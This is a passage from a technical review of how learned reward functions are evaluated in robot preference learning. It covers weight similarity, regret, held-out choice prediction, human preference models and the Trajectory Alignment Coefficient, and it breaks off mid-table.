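The loss in this argument is large because the task is large. The proportional loss is limited, since the detour costs 1.4 times as much as the better route at any scale. With these two sets of weights, and as long as both features are costs, the arm can never pick a route that costs more than 1.5 times the best one. But there is no such limit if the estimate ignores a feature. Suppose the true weights are 0.95 per metre and 0.05 per second, and the arm has learned 1 and 0. The similarity is 0.9986, yet the arm would hold the coffee above the laptop for an hour to save a centimetre of travel.

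The second theorem is that a robot can do well in the training instance and still have a relative reward arbitrarily close to 0 in another. For example, the arm that learned a penalty of 0.6 when the owner's true penalty was 60 has a perfect relative reward of 1 on the old desk. On the larger desk, if the straight route is 2 metres long and the detour 5, the arm goes straight at a true cost of 122 instead of 5, and its relative reward drops to 0.04. The higher the true penalty, the closer the relative reward gets to 0. The weight similarity is only 0.53, which would have been a warning even on the old desk.

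Both theorems show only that bad instances exist, and these can be as contrived as we like. We have to measure how often a robot in an ordinary kitchen or on an ordinary road will meet one.

### Three simulated problems

Wilde and Alonso-Mora used three planning problems for this. The first was navigation with the same kind of robot as before, with an added feature for how close it comes to people. The second was a driving simulator whose four features were keeping speed, distance to another car, staying in lane, and orientation on the road. The third was a robot arm serving drinks, with eight features describing which drink it brings and how it moves over a plate and a stove. The drink-serving trajectories came from the real robot that Wilde and colleagues used in 2021.

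For each problem they drew 100 random weight vectors, with every weight between 0 and 1. They picked some of these as true users and treated all 100 as possible estimates. They repeated this with 40 random seeds, which gave 1,000 combinations of a user and an instance. In each combination they calculated how strongly weight similarity correlated with relative reward over the 100 estimates. They also calculated how strongly relative reward in a training instance correlated with relative reward in test instances.

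| | Navigation | Driving | Drink serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity and relative reward, mean correlation | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.30, 0.96 | −0.39, 0.96 | −0.06, 0.87 |
| Training and test reward, mean correlation | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.50, 0.97 | −0.57, 0.90 | −0.21, 1.00 |
| Training and test reward, mean rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

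A correlation of 0.45 means that a straight line accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The range is at least as important as the mean, because similarity predicted reward almost perfectly for some users in some instances, while for others the estimates with higher similarity tended to yield less reward.

The plots show several patterns behind these averages. In some, the relationship was close to a straight line. In others, nearly every estimate with a similarity above 0.5 earned close to the best possible reward, because the task was easy and many different weights led to much the same path. Similarity predicts reward poorly in these cases, but this is harmless because the reward is high anyway. In the dangerous cases, reward stays low until the similarity is almost perfect. For one user in the navigation problem, estimates with a similarity of about 0.95 had a relative reward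 below 0.25, on a scale normalized within each plot. The average correlation combines harmless and dangerous cases, so a low value doesn't show how often estimates with high similarity lead to bad behaviour.

Another reason to be careful with these numbers is that the estimates were random vectors, which have an average similarity to one another of roughly 0.75 to 0.8. A working learning algorithm should reach a much higher similarity, and the correlations don't directly show whether a rise in similarity from 0.95 to 0.97 is worth having.

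The results with an actual learning algorithm are similar, though. In a driving simulation with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with three-way answers under several ways of choosing the questions. After 20 questions, three of the combinations had almost the same average similarity (0.75, 0.76 and 0.77), and their average relative rewards were 0.97, 1.00 and 0.97. The robot with a similarity of 0.76 drove as well as it could on the trajectories in the test, although its similarity alone would have suggested that it had a lot left to learn.

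Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the correlations between training and test results as weak in both navigation and driving. That is fair for navigation, but driving had a rank correlation of 0.76, so the estimates that did better in training mostly did better in the test too, even if the size of the advantage was hard to predict. This could be of some use to a researcher who only wants to pick the better of two learned rewards. The drink-serving task transferred best, possibly because bringing the wrong drink is a mistake in every instance, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

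### When the robot moves somewhere new

Suppose a robot learns to carry dishes in one kitchen and then moves to another, while the owner's preferences stay the same. Weight similarity doesn't depend on the kitchen, so it also stays the same. But the reward the robot loses may rise or fall, so the relative reward measured in the old kitchen applies only to that kitchen.

This makes it harder to recognize a change in preferences. In the path-planning example, moving the goal roughly doubled A's regret, from 0.08 to 0.17, while the user's weights stayed at (0.5, 0.5). If owners start complaining after a robot moves to a new place, their preferences may have changed, or the move may have exposed an error that was already there. To tell which, we'd need to test the old reward in the new place against answers or ratings given there, and preferably also return to the old place and check whether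 the owners still like what the robot does.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend measuring relative reward or regret in several test instances, which is standard practice elsewhere in machine learning. Randomly chosen instances give an estimate of the average loss in tasks like the ones sampled. Instances chosen to make the loss as large as possible could give a limit on it, at least within the set of tasks searched. They also suggest adjusting the learned weights afterwards. Many different weights usually produce the same behaviour in training, so the robot could choose from these the ones whose worst result in other tasks is best. They did not test this, and their planning problems were fairly simple, so it is unclear how severe the failures are for more complex robots.

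### What robotics papers report in 2026

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) follows part of this advice. It cites Wilde and Alonso-Mora and reports both weight similarity and regret for simulated users who rank robot behaviours. Reporting both was useful in a task where the robot searches for the voice a user likes best. Average similarity was 0.801 for the paper's new method and 0.815 for an older one, a difference no larger than the standard error, but average regret was 0.082 for the new method and 0.033 for the older one. The paper concludes that the new method is at most 0.03 worse than its rivals on any task, which is hard to reconcile with the difference in average regret. Its description of the simulations mentions no separate test instances.

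*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) also reports similarity and regret, in a study with 101 participants and a known true reward. It averages regret over all the weights the robot still considers possible, while Dennler and colleagues calculate it for a single best estimate. The two papers' regret figures aren't comparable, because a robot that is still unsure can have a good best estimate and a high average regret.

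Other papers measure prediction and behaviour but not similarity, which makes sense when the reward is a neural network whose individual weights have no meaning. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested five ways of learning a reward from 60 comparisons on 12 simulated tasks, mostly with simulated answers. Their own method matched or beat the others in log-likelihood on held-out comparisons from the same tasks. However, policies trained on the learned rewards had similar returns for all five methods, so better prediction made little difference to how well the robots did on these tasks.

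*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on behaviour. It reports success rates for ten manipulation tasks, returns for four locomotion tasks, and a small test with ten human labellers. The robot's hand starts in a random position each time, so the policies face some variation, but each policy is trained and tested on the same task. The reported scores are the peak of a smoothed training curve. Someone without access to the true success rate couldn't tell where that peak was and might deploy a worse version of the policy.

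Of these papers, only Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, clearly measure regret in new instances. Their simulated robot moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces, and they calculate the regret of its chosen actions in scenes held out from training. Some of their simulated users give extra weight to rare disasters such as collisions. A learner that allowed for this had much lower regret in the held-out scenes than one that assumed users average over the possible outcomes. The results are preliminary, involve no human participants, and use held-out scenes from the same simulator as the training scenes.

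*CRED* instead changes the environment while the robot is still learning. It criticizes earlier methods for asking all their questions in one fixed environment, where some differences between rewards never show up. Its algorithm therefore also chooses the setting for each question, for instance by moving the objects on a table, changing the terrain on a delivery route or increasing the wind in a spacecraft-landing game. On the owner's desk, it could show her a longer detour and ask whether she still prefers it. Her answer would help distinguish a penalty of 0.6 from one of 60 before the arm reached the larger desk.

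## Predicting the choices people actually made

Unlike regret and weight similarity, prediction tests work for real people, whose true reward nobody knows. Researchers fit a reward to some of a person's comparisons and check how well it predicts the rest.

Suppose the laptop's owner answered three held-out comparisons, and the model gave the choices she made probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Two of these are above one half, so the accuracy is 2/3. The mean log-likelihood is

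$$\frac{\ln 0.9+\ln 0.6+\ln 0.3}{3}\approx\frac{-0.11-0.51-1.20}{3}\approx-0.61,$$

which is only a little better than the −0.69 of a coin toss.

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the model was, as the previous section showed. Log-likelihood does, but it doesn't show how the errors are spread. A model that gave each of her three choices a probability of 0.545 would also score −0.61, with an accuracy of 100%. Neither number reflects the stakes, since the comparison the model got wrong could be between two nearly identical routes or between a dry laptop and a wet one. If researchers pick the held-out answers at random instead of taking the latest ones, a good score is little evidence about what she will choose next month.

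### Two theories of what people compare

A prediction depends on both the reward function and the preference model, which describes how people get from what they want to an answer. Even if the learned reward matches exactly what the owner wants, it can predict her answers badly when the preference model is wrong. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, first posted in 2022, compares two preference models.

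The usual theory is that people compare the total reward inside each segment, known as its partial return. This is the quantity in the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section. The alternative is that people compare the quality of the decisions. Its measure is the segment's regret, which is how far the segment falls short of the best the agent could have done from the same starting point. (In the previous section, regret meant the reward lost by acting on a learned reward. Here it is a property of a single segment.)

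Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 points on the step that reaches its destination, which is five steps away. In clip A it drives two steps towards the destination, and in clip B it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a 50% chance of either choice, even though most of us would pick A.

To calculate regret, write $V^*(s)$ for the most reward the van can still expect to collect from state $s$. If nothing depends on chance, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ with partial return $R(\sigma)$ is

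$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left[R(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right].$$

The regret model replaces the difference in partial return in the Bradley–Terry formula with regret(B) − regret(A), so it predicts that people tend to choose the segment with less regret.

At the start, the van can earn 46 points. After clip A it can earn 48 more, so the regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. After clip B it can earn 44 more, so the regret is 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people pick A 98% of the time.

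When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares the expected result of each action with the expected result of the best one. Buying a winning lottery ticket then has the same regret as buying a losing one, because both were the same bad decision. The partial-return model predicts that people would prefer buying the winning ticket to buying no ticket. People can probably judge either way, and the paper suggests that training or question design could push them towards one or the other.

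### What unlimited answers would reveal

The paper calls a preference model identifiable if, given unlimited answers for every possible pair of segments, every reward that fits those answers perfectly has the same best policies as the true reward.

The regret model is identifiable, whether or not the answers contain errors. A segment has zero regret, the minimum, exactly when all its actions are optimal. With unlimited answers, we can rank the segments by regret, and those with the least regret contain only optimal actions. These segments show which actions are best in each state, which is enough to determine the best policies.

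The partial-return model can fail in several ways, including the problem from the first section, where error-free answers rank the possible outcomes but don't show whether a risk is worth taking. Answers based on regret do show this. If a gamble has equal chances of winning 11 points and losing 10, a person who compares regret prefers it to a safe 0, even when the clip shows it losing. If the prize were 9 points, she would prefer the safe 0.

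Another failure occurs even if her answers contain errors. Adding the same number of points to every step doesn't change any choice between segments of equal length. But adding 2 points turns the van's penalty of 1 point per step into a reward of 1 point, so the best policy is to drive around forever without delivering anything. With single-step segments, partial returns also contain no information about how much less later rewards count.

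These results concern which answers would be most useful to receive. They don't show that people give such answers, and the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action.

### The delivery game

The researchers built a game on a 10-by-10 grid to find out how people actually answer. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. The van also loses 1 point for each step on ordinary road and 2 for each step on brick, gains 1 for a coin, and loses 1 for a roadblock. Participants learned these rules by reading instructions and driving the van themselves, with the points expressed as dollars. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

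The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the data of 50. They removed 58 who did badly on questions about the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs. These exclusions make sense for testing a theory of how people use a reward they understand. But researchers can apply the sheep rule only if they already know which answer is wrong, and they wouldn't know that if they were trying to discover what someone wants.

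The first test gave both preference models the true reward and fitted only the scale of the points for each. In tenfold cross-validation, where each tenth of the answers serves once as the test set, the mean log-likelihood was −0.62 for partial return and −0.57 for regret. These scores are equivalent to giving every choice a probability of 54% and 57%, respectively. The difference is modest, and both scores look poor partly because an answer of "same" counts as half a vote for each segment, so its log-likelihood is at most −0.69 under either model.

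The size of the gap also depends on which pairs people saw. For the first and larger batch of questions, the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed. Such pairs help show which model is better, but the advantage might be smaller on randomly chosen pairs. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still depended on how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened. The rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings match, was at least 0.3. This shows more directly that people were taking into account something that partial return leaves out.

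The researchers then hid the true reward, learned a new one from the answers, and calculated the best policy for it. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. With 181 or more answers, both preference models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model.

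This comparison included a second batch of answers, which the researchers collected purely to help the partial-return model. With the first batch alone, that model's policies always did worse than random driving, while the regret model's were always near-optimal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that a batch like the second pairs a full segment with one that ends early. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes the totals of these two segments by different amounts, so the answers can rule out rewards that make endless driving look good.

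That failure shows a serious limit of testing on held-out choices. If all the segments in the test have the same length, a reward that sends the van to its destination and one that keeps it driving forever can give exactly the same choice probabilities under the partial-return model, so more held-out pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

The regret model also has a practical drawback. Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable reward from each state, which changes whenever the learned reward changes. The researchers used an approximation that worked for a small grid and a reward with six features, but it would be harder to apply to a robot with many joints.

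### Training people to fit the model

If people's answers don't fit the preference model, we can look for a better model or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people's answers towards either partial return or regret in several versions of the delivery game. Their participants all learned the same true reward.

One experiment displayed the partial return or regret of each segment beside it. This needs the true reward, so it only shows how far people can be influenced under ideal conditions. Another experiment taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them feedback on practice questions. A follow-up gave the same training in the delivery game and then asked for preferences in a space-themed game with different rewards. The simplest intervention changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?",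 and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | choices closer, learned reward better | choices closer, learned reward better |
| Training in the same game | 10 | choices closer, learned reward worse | choices closer, learned reward better |
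| Training, then a new game | 10 | choices closer, learned reward better | choices no closer, learned reward better |
| Changing the question | 9 | choices slightly closer, learned reward better | no significant change in choices, learned reward better |

Here "better" means that the learned reward led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's reward did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from the curves, without a statistical test.

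The tests of whether choices moved closer treat each answer as independent, but the roughly 500 answers in each training group came from only ten people, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest. To get ten usable people for each group, the researchers removed nine people from the control group and nine from the partial-return group, but only one from the regret group. The people who remained may therefore have differed in more than their training.

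A question's effect can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that take the van to a random place, the researchers asked some people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this would make people consider where the van ended up, including any luck along the way. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it moved answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

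### Better measurement or different measurement?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their interventions as a way of changing how people express a reward without changing the reward itself. There is a good case for this, because an algorithm has to know what people's answers refer to. People asked "Which path do you prefer?" have to decide for themselves whether to judge the outcome or the decision. A clearer question may remove that ambiguity without telling them what to want.

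In training, people in the partial-return group also practised ignoring what might happen after the clip. They were finally asked which path had the highest "score so far", which is a matter of calculation. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3 for its own rule. So the partial-return group had learned to give answers that they often didn't agree with.

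It's also unclear how this would work for someone whose reward nobody knows. The participants could add up a score because they had learned the value of a coin and a roadblock, but the laptop's owner has no list of values for coffee and keyboards. She could still say which route shows better decision-making, so the change of wording is easier to use outside the laboratory, though its effects were weaker.

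Predicting held-out choices can't show whether an intervention improved the measurement. If trained people make the choices used for both fitting and testing, prediction improves whenever they consistently follow the rule they were taught, whatever it is. In the table, training people to use partial return made their choices fit the model better but made the learned reward worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the identifiability problem. Regret training in the new game improved the learned reward but not the fit.

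We need another standard, such as the true reward in a game or a real user's ratings of what the robot does afterwards. By that standard, regret training looks like an improvement in these small experiments, and partial-return training gave mixed results. People who have practised a rule might keep using it in their ratings, so an untrained group should also rate the final behaviour.

### Six simulated users with the same theory

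Simulated users avoid the problem of interpretation because their answering rule is known exactly. The six in B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, all come from one program with five settings. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces a segment's total reward with

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a segment with $H$ steps.

The number $\beta$ sets how consistent the user is. If one segment is better by 1 point, the user picks it half the time with $\beta=0$, 73% of the time with $\beta=1$, and over 99% of the time with $\beta=5$. Stoc uses $\beta=1$, and the other five have no randomness of this kind. Myopic has $\gamma=0.9$, so a reward ten steps before the end of the clip counts for 35% of its full value. The other three settings are the thresholds for Skip and Equal and the error rate for Mistake.

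The type of error affects what counts as a good prediction score. Even the true reward can predict only 90% of Mistake's answers on average, with a best possible log-likelihood of about −0.33 per answer. Mistake gets obvious comparisons wrong as often as close ones, while Stoc's errors are mostly on close ones. A learner that assumes Bradley–Terry errors will treat Mistake's wrong answers to obvious questions as evidence that the gap in reward is small.

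Lee and colleagues tested their algorithms on walking tasks with a two-legged and a four-legged figure, and on two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. On the difficult four-legged task, Equal and Skip were more useful teachers than the error-free Oracle. It may be better for a teacher to say that two bad clips are equally bad than to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues point out that their program can also combine several kinds of error. But a combination would still leave out where the robot is at the end of the clip, which people considered in the delivery game. All six users judge only the reward inside the clip, so an algorithm could handle every error in the benchmark and still misinterpret someone who judges decisions.

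### A crowd and a program judge the same clips

The walking experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, described in the first section, directly compared people's judgments with those of an error-free simulated user. In the first round of questions, both judged the same 200 pairs of clips, because the figure had not yet learned anything about its task. The researchers discarded 27 pairs that most people said they couldn't judge. They then trained a policy briefly on each set of labels and scored each policy against one trained on the true reward.

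| After the first round | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and program gave the same label | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score with the crowd's labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score with the program's labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Score with the 100 pairs people agreed on most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Score with the 100 pairs people agreed on least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The crowd's labels produced better policies than the program's, even though the policies were scored with the same reward the program used to label clips. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people labeled some pairs as ties and the program never did. Early clips show mostly random movement, so a program that labels one clip in every pair as better turns tiny differences in reward into definite preferences. Lee and colleagues' results with Equal agree with this.

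The ties also make the agreement rates misleadingly low, because every tie in the crowd's labels counts as a mismatch. Agreement with the labels was a poor predictor of how the policies would compare. Running had the lowest agreement but the smallest difference in scores.

For standing and walking, keeping only the pairs people agreed on did worse than choosing 100 pairs at random (the crowd's scores in the second row). Pairs that people find difficult may contain information that obvious pairs don't.

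### Labels change as the robot improves

The crowd's early advantage did not last (the first section gives the later scores). Metcalf and colleagues conclude that comparisons become harder for people as the behaviour approaches the target, so the quality of the labels changes during training. This is plausible, because two clips of competent walking look more alike than a clip of walking and a clip of falling over.

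Their other results are less clear. Agreement between the crowd and the program fell for walking in the last two rounds but rose slightly for standing and running. People also agreed with one another much more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Metcalf and colleagues interpret this as a sign that choosing had become easier, perhaps because more pairs contained one clearly better clip.

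These findings can be compatible, because people may agree more often and still want a slightly different walk from the one the benchmark rewards. In one example, the figure that people had taught to walk had both feet off the ground, so it was running. Also, the last questions came after 190,000 steps of training, and the figure then practised for another 310,000 steps on a reward that nobody corrected. Small faults in the crowd's reward may have become important only when the figure reached movements that no one had judged. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations from the possibility that the movements were hard to judge. Since each label was the majority view of 50 people, labels from a single owner would probably contain more errors.

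Prediction scores from different stages of training aren't directly comparable. Suppose a person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the better clip in a typical early pair is ahead by 3 points. The true reward predicts 95% of her answers. Later the clips are more alike and the gap is half a point, so the same true reward predicts only 62%. A researcher who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that the learned reward had deteriorated or that the person's preferences had changed.

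To check, the researcher could mix some of the early pairs into the later sessions. If the participant answers them as she did before, the new pairs are probably just harder. If her answers have changed, either her preferences or her way of judging must have changed.

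## Scoring a reward by how it ranks behaviour

Prediction scores such as log-likelihood depend on a preference model, which may be wrong. A simpler test, which needs no such model, measures how well a person's ranking of several trajectories agrees with a ranking of the same trajectories by total reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) call their version of this measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. It can be computed without knowing the true reward, and it works for handwritten reward functions as well as learned ones.

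### Counting pairs

The score is based on pairs of trajectories that the person has compared. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ the pairs that only the person ties. The score is

$$\sigma_{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

This is a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b. It is 1 if the orders match completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

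Suppose the laptop's owner ranks five of the arm's trajectories, which gives ten pairs. The learned reward agrees with her on seven pairs, disagrees on two, and gives equal totals to the trajectories in the last pair, although she prefers one of them. The score is

$$\frac{7-2}{\sqrt{(7+2+1)(7+2+0)}}=\frac{5}{\sqrt{90}}\approx 0.53.$$

Without ties, the score is just twice the prediction accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8. Like accuracy, it ignores the stakes.

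It also lets people rank gambles between trajectories. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives a car 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It ranks these three outcomes as any sensible person would, so it scores 1. Suppose we add a drive with a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of ending in a crash. Its expected reward is $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. One pair in six is now wrong, and the score falls to 0.67. A ranking can reveal this problem of risk, described in the first section, only if the ranking includes a gamble.

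### Changes that leave the score alone

Muslimani and colleagues prove two invariance properties for tasks that never end. The first is that the score stays the same if we multiply the reward by a positive number or add a constant to every step, because neither changes the order of the totals. Adding a constant can change that order in tasks that can end early, such as the delivery game in the previous section.

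The second property concerns potential shaping, from the first section. Over an endless trajectory, only the potential $\Phi$ of the starting state $s_0$ doesn't cancel, so the expected total becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{r'}]=\mathbb{E}[G_r]-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

If two trajectories have the same starting state or distribution of starting states, their totals change by the same amount and their order stays the same. If the starting distributions differ, some choice of $\Phi$ will reverse the order, so the owner should compare routes that begin at the same spot on the desk. The guarantee also doesn't cover the clips of a second or two that many preference-learning experiments use, because short clips can end in different states and the terms for those states don't cancel.

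### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people design rewards. Their 11 participants all had experience with reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

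Participants saw two reward functions at a time and picked the one that better matched a domain expert's preferences. They could consult the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. A pick counted as correct if agents trained on that reward function did better at the task.

| Information on screen | Correct picks | Perceived workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and score | 93% | 1.96 |
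| Reward functions, score and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants also tended to be faster with the score, but these differences were not statistically significant, and the times do not include producing the ranking.

These are large improvements, but no real domain expert took part. The researchers ranked the 12 trajectories by the number of steps without hunger, and used the same measure to determine which picks were correct. So the study shows that practitioners can make good use of an accurate ranking, but it doesn't show that the score captures what a person wants. The choices were also fairly coarse, because in 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the better one averaged 30 to 52 steps without hunger, while agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than 2.

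### Tuning and learning rewards with the score

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a real person's judgments and a harder task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game, based on the goal of landing on the pad. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match those preferences. All of them could see the total reward their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score after every change.

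The six rewards tuned with the score led to landings on the pad in an average of 63% of test flights (standard error 18 percentage points), compared with 20% (standard error 20 points) for the five tuned without it (one-sided p = 0.042). With five people, a mean and standard error of 20% are possible only if one person's reward nearly always worked and the other four hardly ever did. The result is encouraging but depends on very few people. Participants who had the score also reported a 30% lower workload, although they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

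This effort is a reason to have an algorithm maximise the score instead. The original score is hard to maximise because it changes only when a pair switches order, so small adjustments to the weights usually have no effect. Muslimani and colleagues therefore introduce a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

$$\tilde\sigma_{TAC}=\mathbb{E}\left[y\tanh\big(\alpha(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))\big)\right].$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ and −1 if she prefers $\tau_2$, and $G$ is the total reward. As $\alpha$ grows, this approaches the original score for data without ties.

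Unlike the usual Bradley–Terry fitting, Soft-TAC gives little influence to answers that strongly contradict the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward puts the detour 5 points ahead and the owner picks the straight route. In Bradley–Terry fitting, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, so this answer has a strong influence. With Soft-TAC and $\alpha=1$, the slope is only 0.0002, so the answer has almost no effect. That is useful if the owner pressed the wrong button. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large $\alpha$, errors don't change which reward is best as long as every answer is more likely to be right than wrong and some reward fits all the correct answers.

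But the owner may have picked the straight route because she bought the spill-proof keyboard. An algorithm that started from the old reward and updated it with Soft-TAC could then ignore the answers that show her preferences have changed. The experiments all used fixed preferences, so they don't test this.

| Task and measure | Source of the preferences | Soft-TAC | Usual method | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
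| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | one person | 70% | 50% | 0.29 |
| Reacher (a simulated arm), return | ratings from 6 or 7 people | −23.3 | −30.6 | 0.055 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot), return | ratings from 6 or 7 people | 1,011 | 991 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo 7 (a racing game), lap time | recorded lap times | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 0.003 |

The only statistically significant advantage in this table is on the task where no person supplied the preferences. In that task the algorithm had to learn just one weight, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC set it to 7.0, while the usual method set it to 0.5 because wrongly predicted pairs cancelled out the influence of the others. On all three tasks with human data, training on the environments' own rewards did much better, with scores of 100%, −3.5 and 2,540.

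Muslimani and colleagues also used Soft-TAC to learn rewards for an aggressive and a timid driving style from 118 comparisons. The two rewards produced clearly different drivers, with the aggressive one overtaking and crashing more. This shows that a learned reward can express a style as well as a goal, although the preferences again came from measurements such as collisions.

### How many comparisons the score needs

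In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the score to choose which rewards to train agents on. In each round, a language model writes ten reward functions for a racing agent. Training an agent takes a lot of computation, so only the five rewards with the highest alignment scores are used for training. A vision-language model, which can process video as well as text, then compares every pair of the five trained agents. These ten comparisons are added to the data used to score the next round's rewards.

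The filter works only if a reward's score before training predicts how much the judge will like the trained agent. To check this, Ma and colleagues pooled 400 comparisons from their experiments, calculated scores from random subsets of different sizes, and counted how often the higher-scoring reward had produced the preferred agent. The predictions were comfortably better than guessing only when the scores used about 100 comparisons or more. Each run had collected at most 30 when it filtered its last round of rewards, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter probably did little good.

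Even 100 may be slightly optimistic, because the scores were tested partly on the same comparisons used to calculate them. The judge was also a model, which agreed with human judges 74% of the time, compared with 79% agreement among the human judges themselves.

One hundred comparisons isn't a general threshold. In the grid-world study by Muslimani and colleagues, scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. Twelve trajectories provide more data than the number suggests, because a full ranking of them contains 66 pairs, and that ranking had no errors. The Gran Turismo rewards were also harder to tell apart because they were built from very similar components.

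A rough calculation shows why ten comparisons are too few. Suppose a reward matches 70% of a person's choices, so its true score is 0.4. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of the measured score is about 0.29 with 10 comparisons, 0.17 with 30 and 0.09 with 100. With ten comparisons, this reward could easily score 0 or 0.8.

This is a serious problem if preferences change before there is enough data. Suppose the laptop's owner answers ten comparisons a week and her preferences change every two months. She will give fewer than 100 answers before her preferences change again. A researcher can either use only her latest answers, which may be too few, or combine them with older answers that no longer reflect what she wants.

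Pooling answers from before and after a change in preferences can select the wrong reward. Suppose the owner gave 70 answers before the change and 30 after it, the change reversed 40% of her choices, and a reward's score is its agreements minus its disagreements, divided by the number of answers. A reward that fits her old preferences perfectly agrees with all 70 old answers and 18 of the new ones, so it scores 0.76. A reward that fits her current preferences perfectly agrees with all 30 new answers and 42 of the old ones, so it scores 0.44. On the new answers alone, the current reward would score 1 and the old one 0.2, so checking recent answers separately would reveal a change this large. But if the change reversed only 10% of her choices, the two rewards would differ on about three of the 30 new comparisons, and a couple of careless answers could change which one scores higher.

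### Letting an algorithm rank the policies

Another way to deal with scarce comparisons is to generate a longer ranking from them. Wang, Ou and colleagues do this with the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They argue that comparing pairs of trajectories is too coarse to distinguish a good reward from a mediocre one.

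Their algorithm puts all the preferred trajectories in one pile and all the rejected ones in another. It assumes that the preferred pile comes from an expert who acts optimally under the true reward. It trains a first policy to imitate the rejected pile. From the preferred pile, it estimates $Q_E(s,a)$, the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the expert take over afterwards. It then moves the policy towards actions with higher values:

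$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_E(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Repeating this step produces a sequence of policies that should run from worst to best. To test a reward, the algorithm runs several of these policies, ranks them by their average total under that reward, and compares the ranking with the original sequence. The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over the starting states. For $K$ policies without ties it is

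$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between policy $k$'s two ranks. With five policies, a reward that swaps the last two scores $1-12/120=0.9$.

Wang and colleagues compared the two coefficients in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task.

| Reward | Trajectory coefficient, both tasks | Policy coefficient, grid world | Policy coefficient, HalfCheetah |
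|---|---|---|---|
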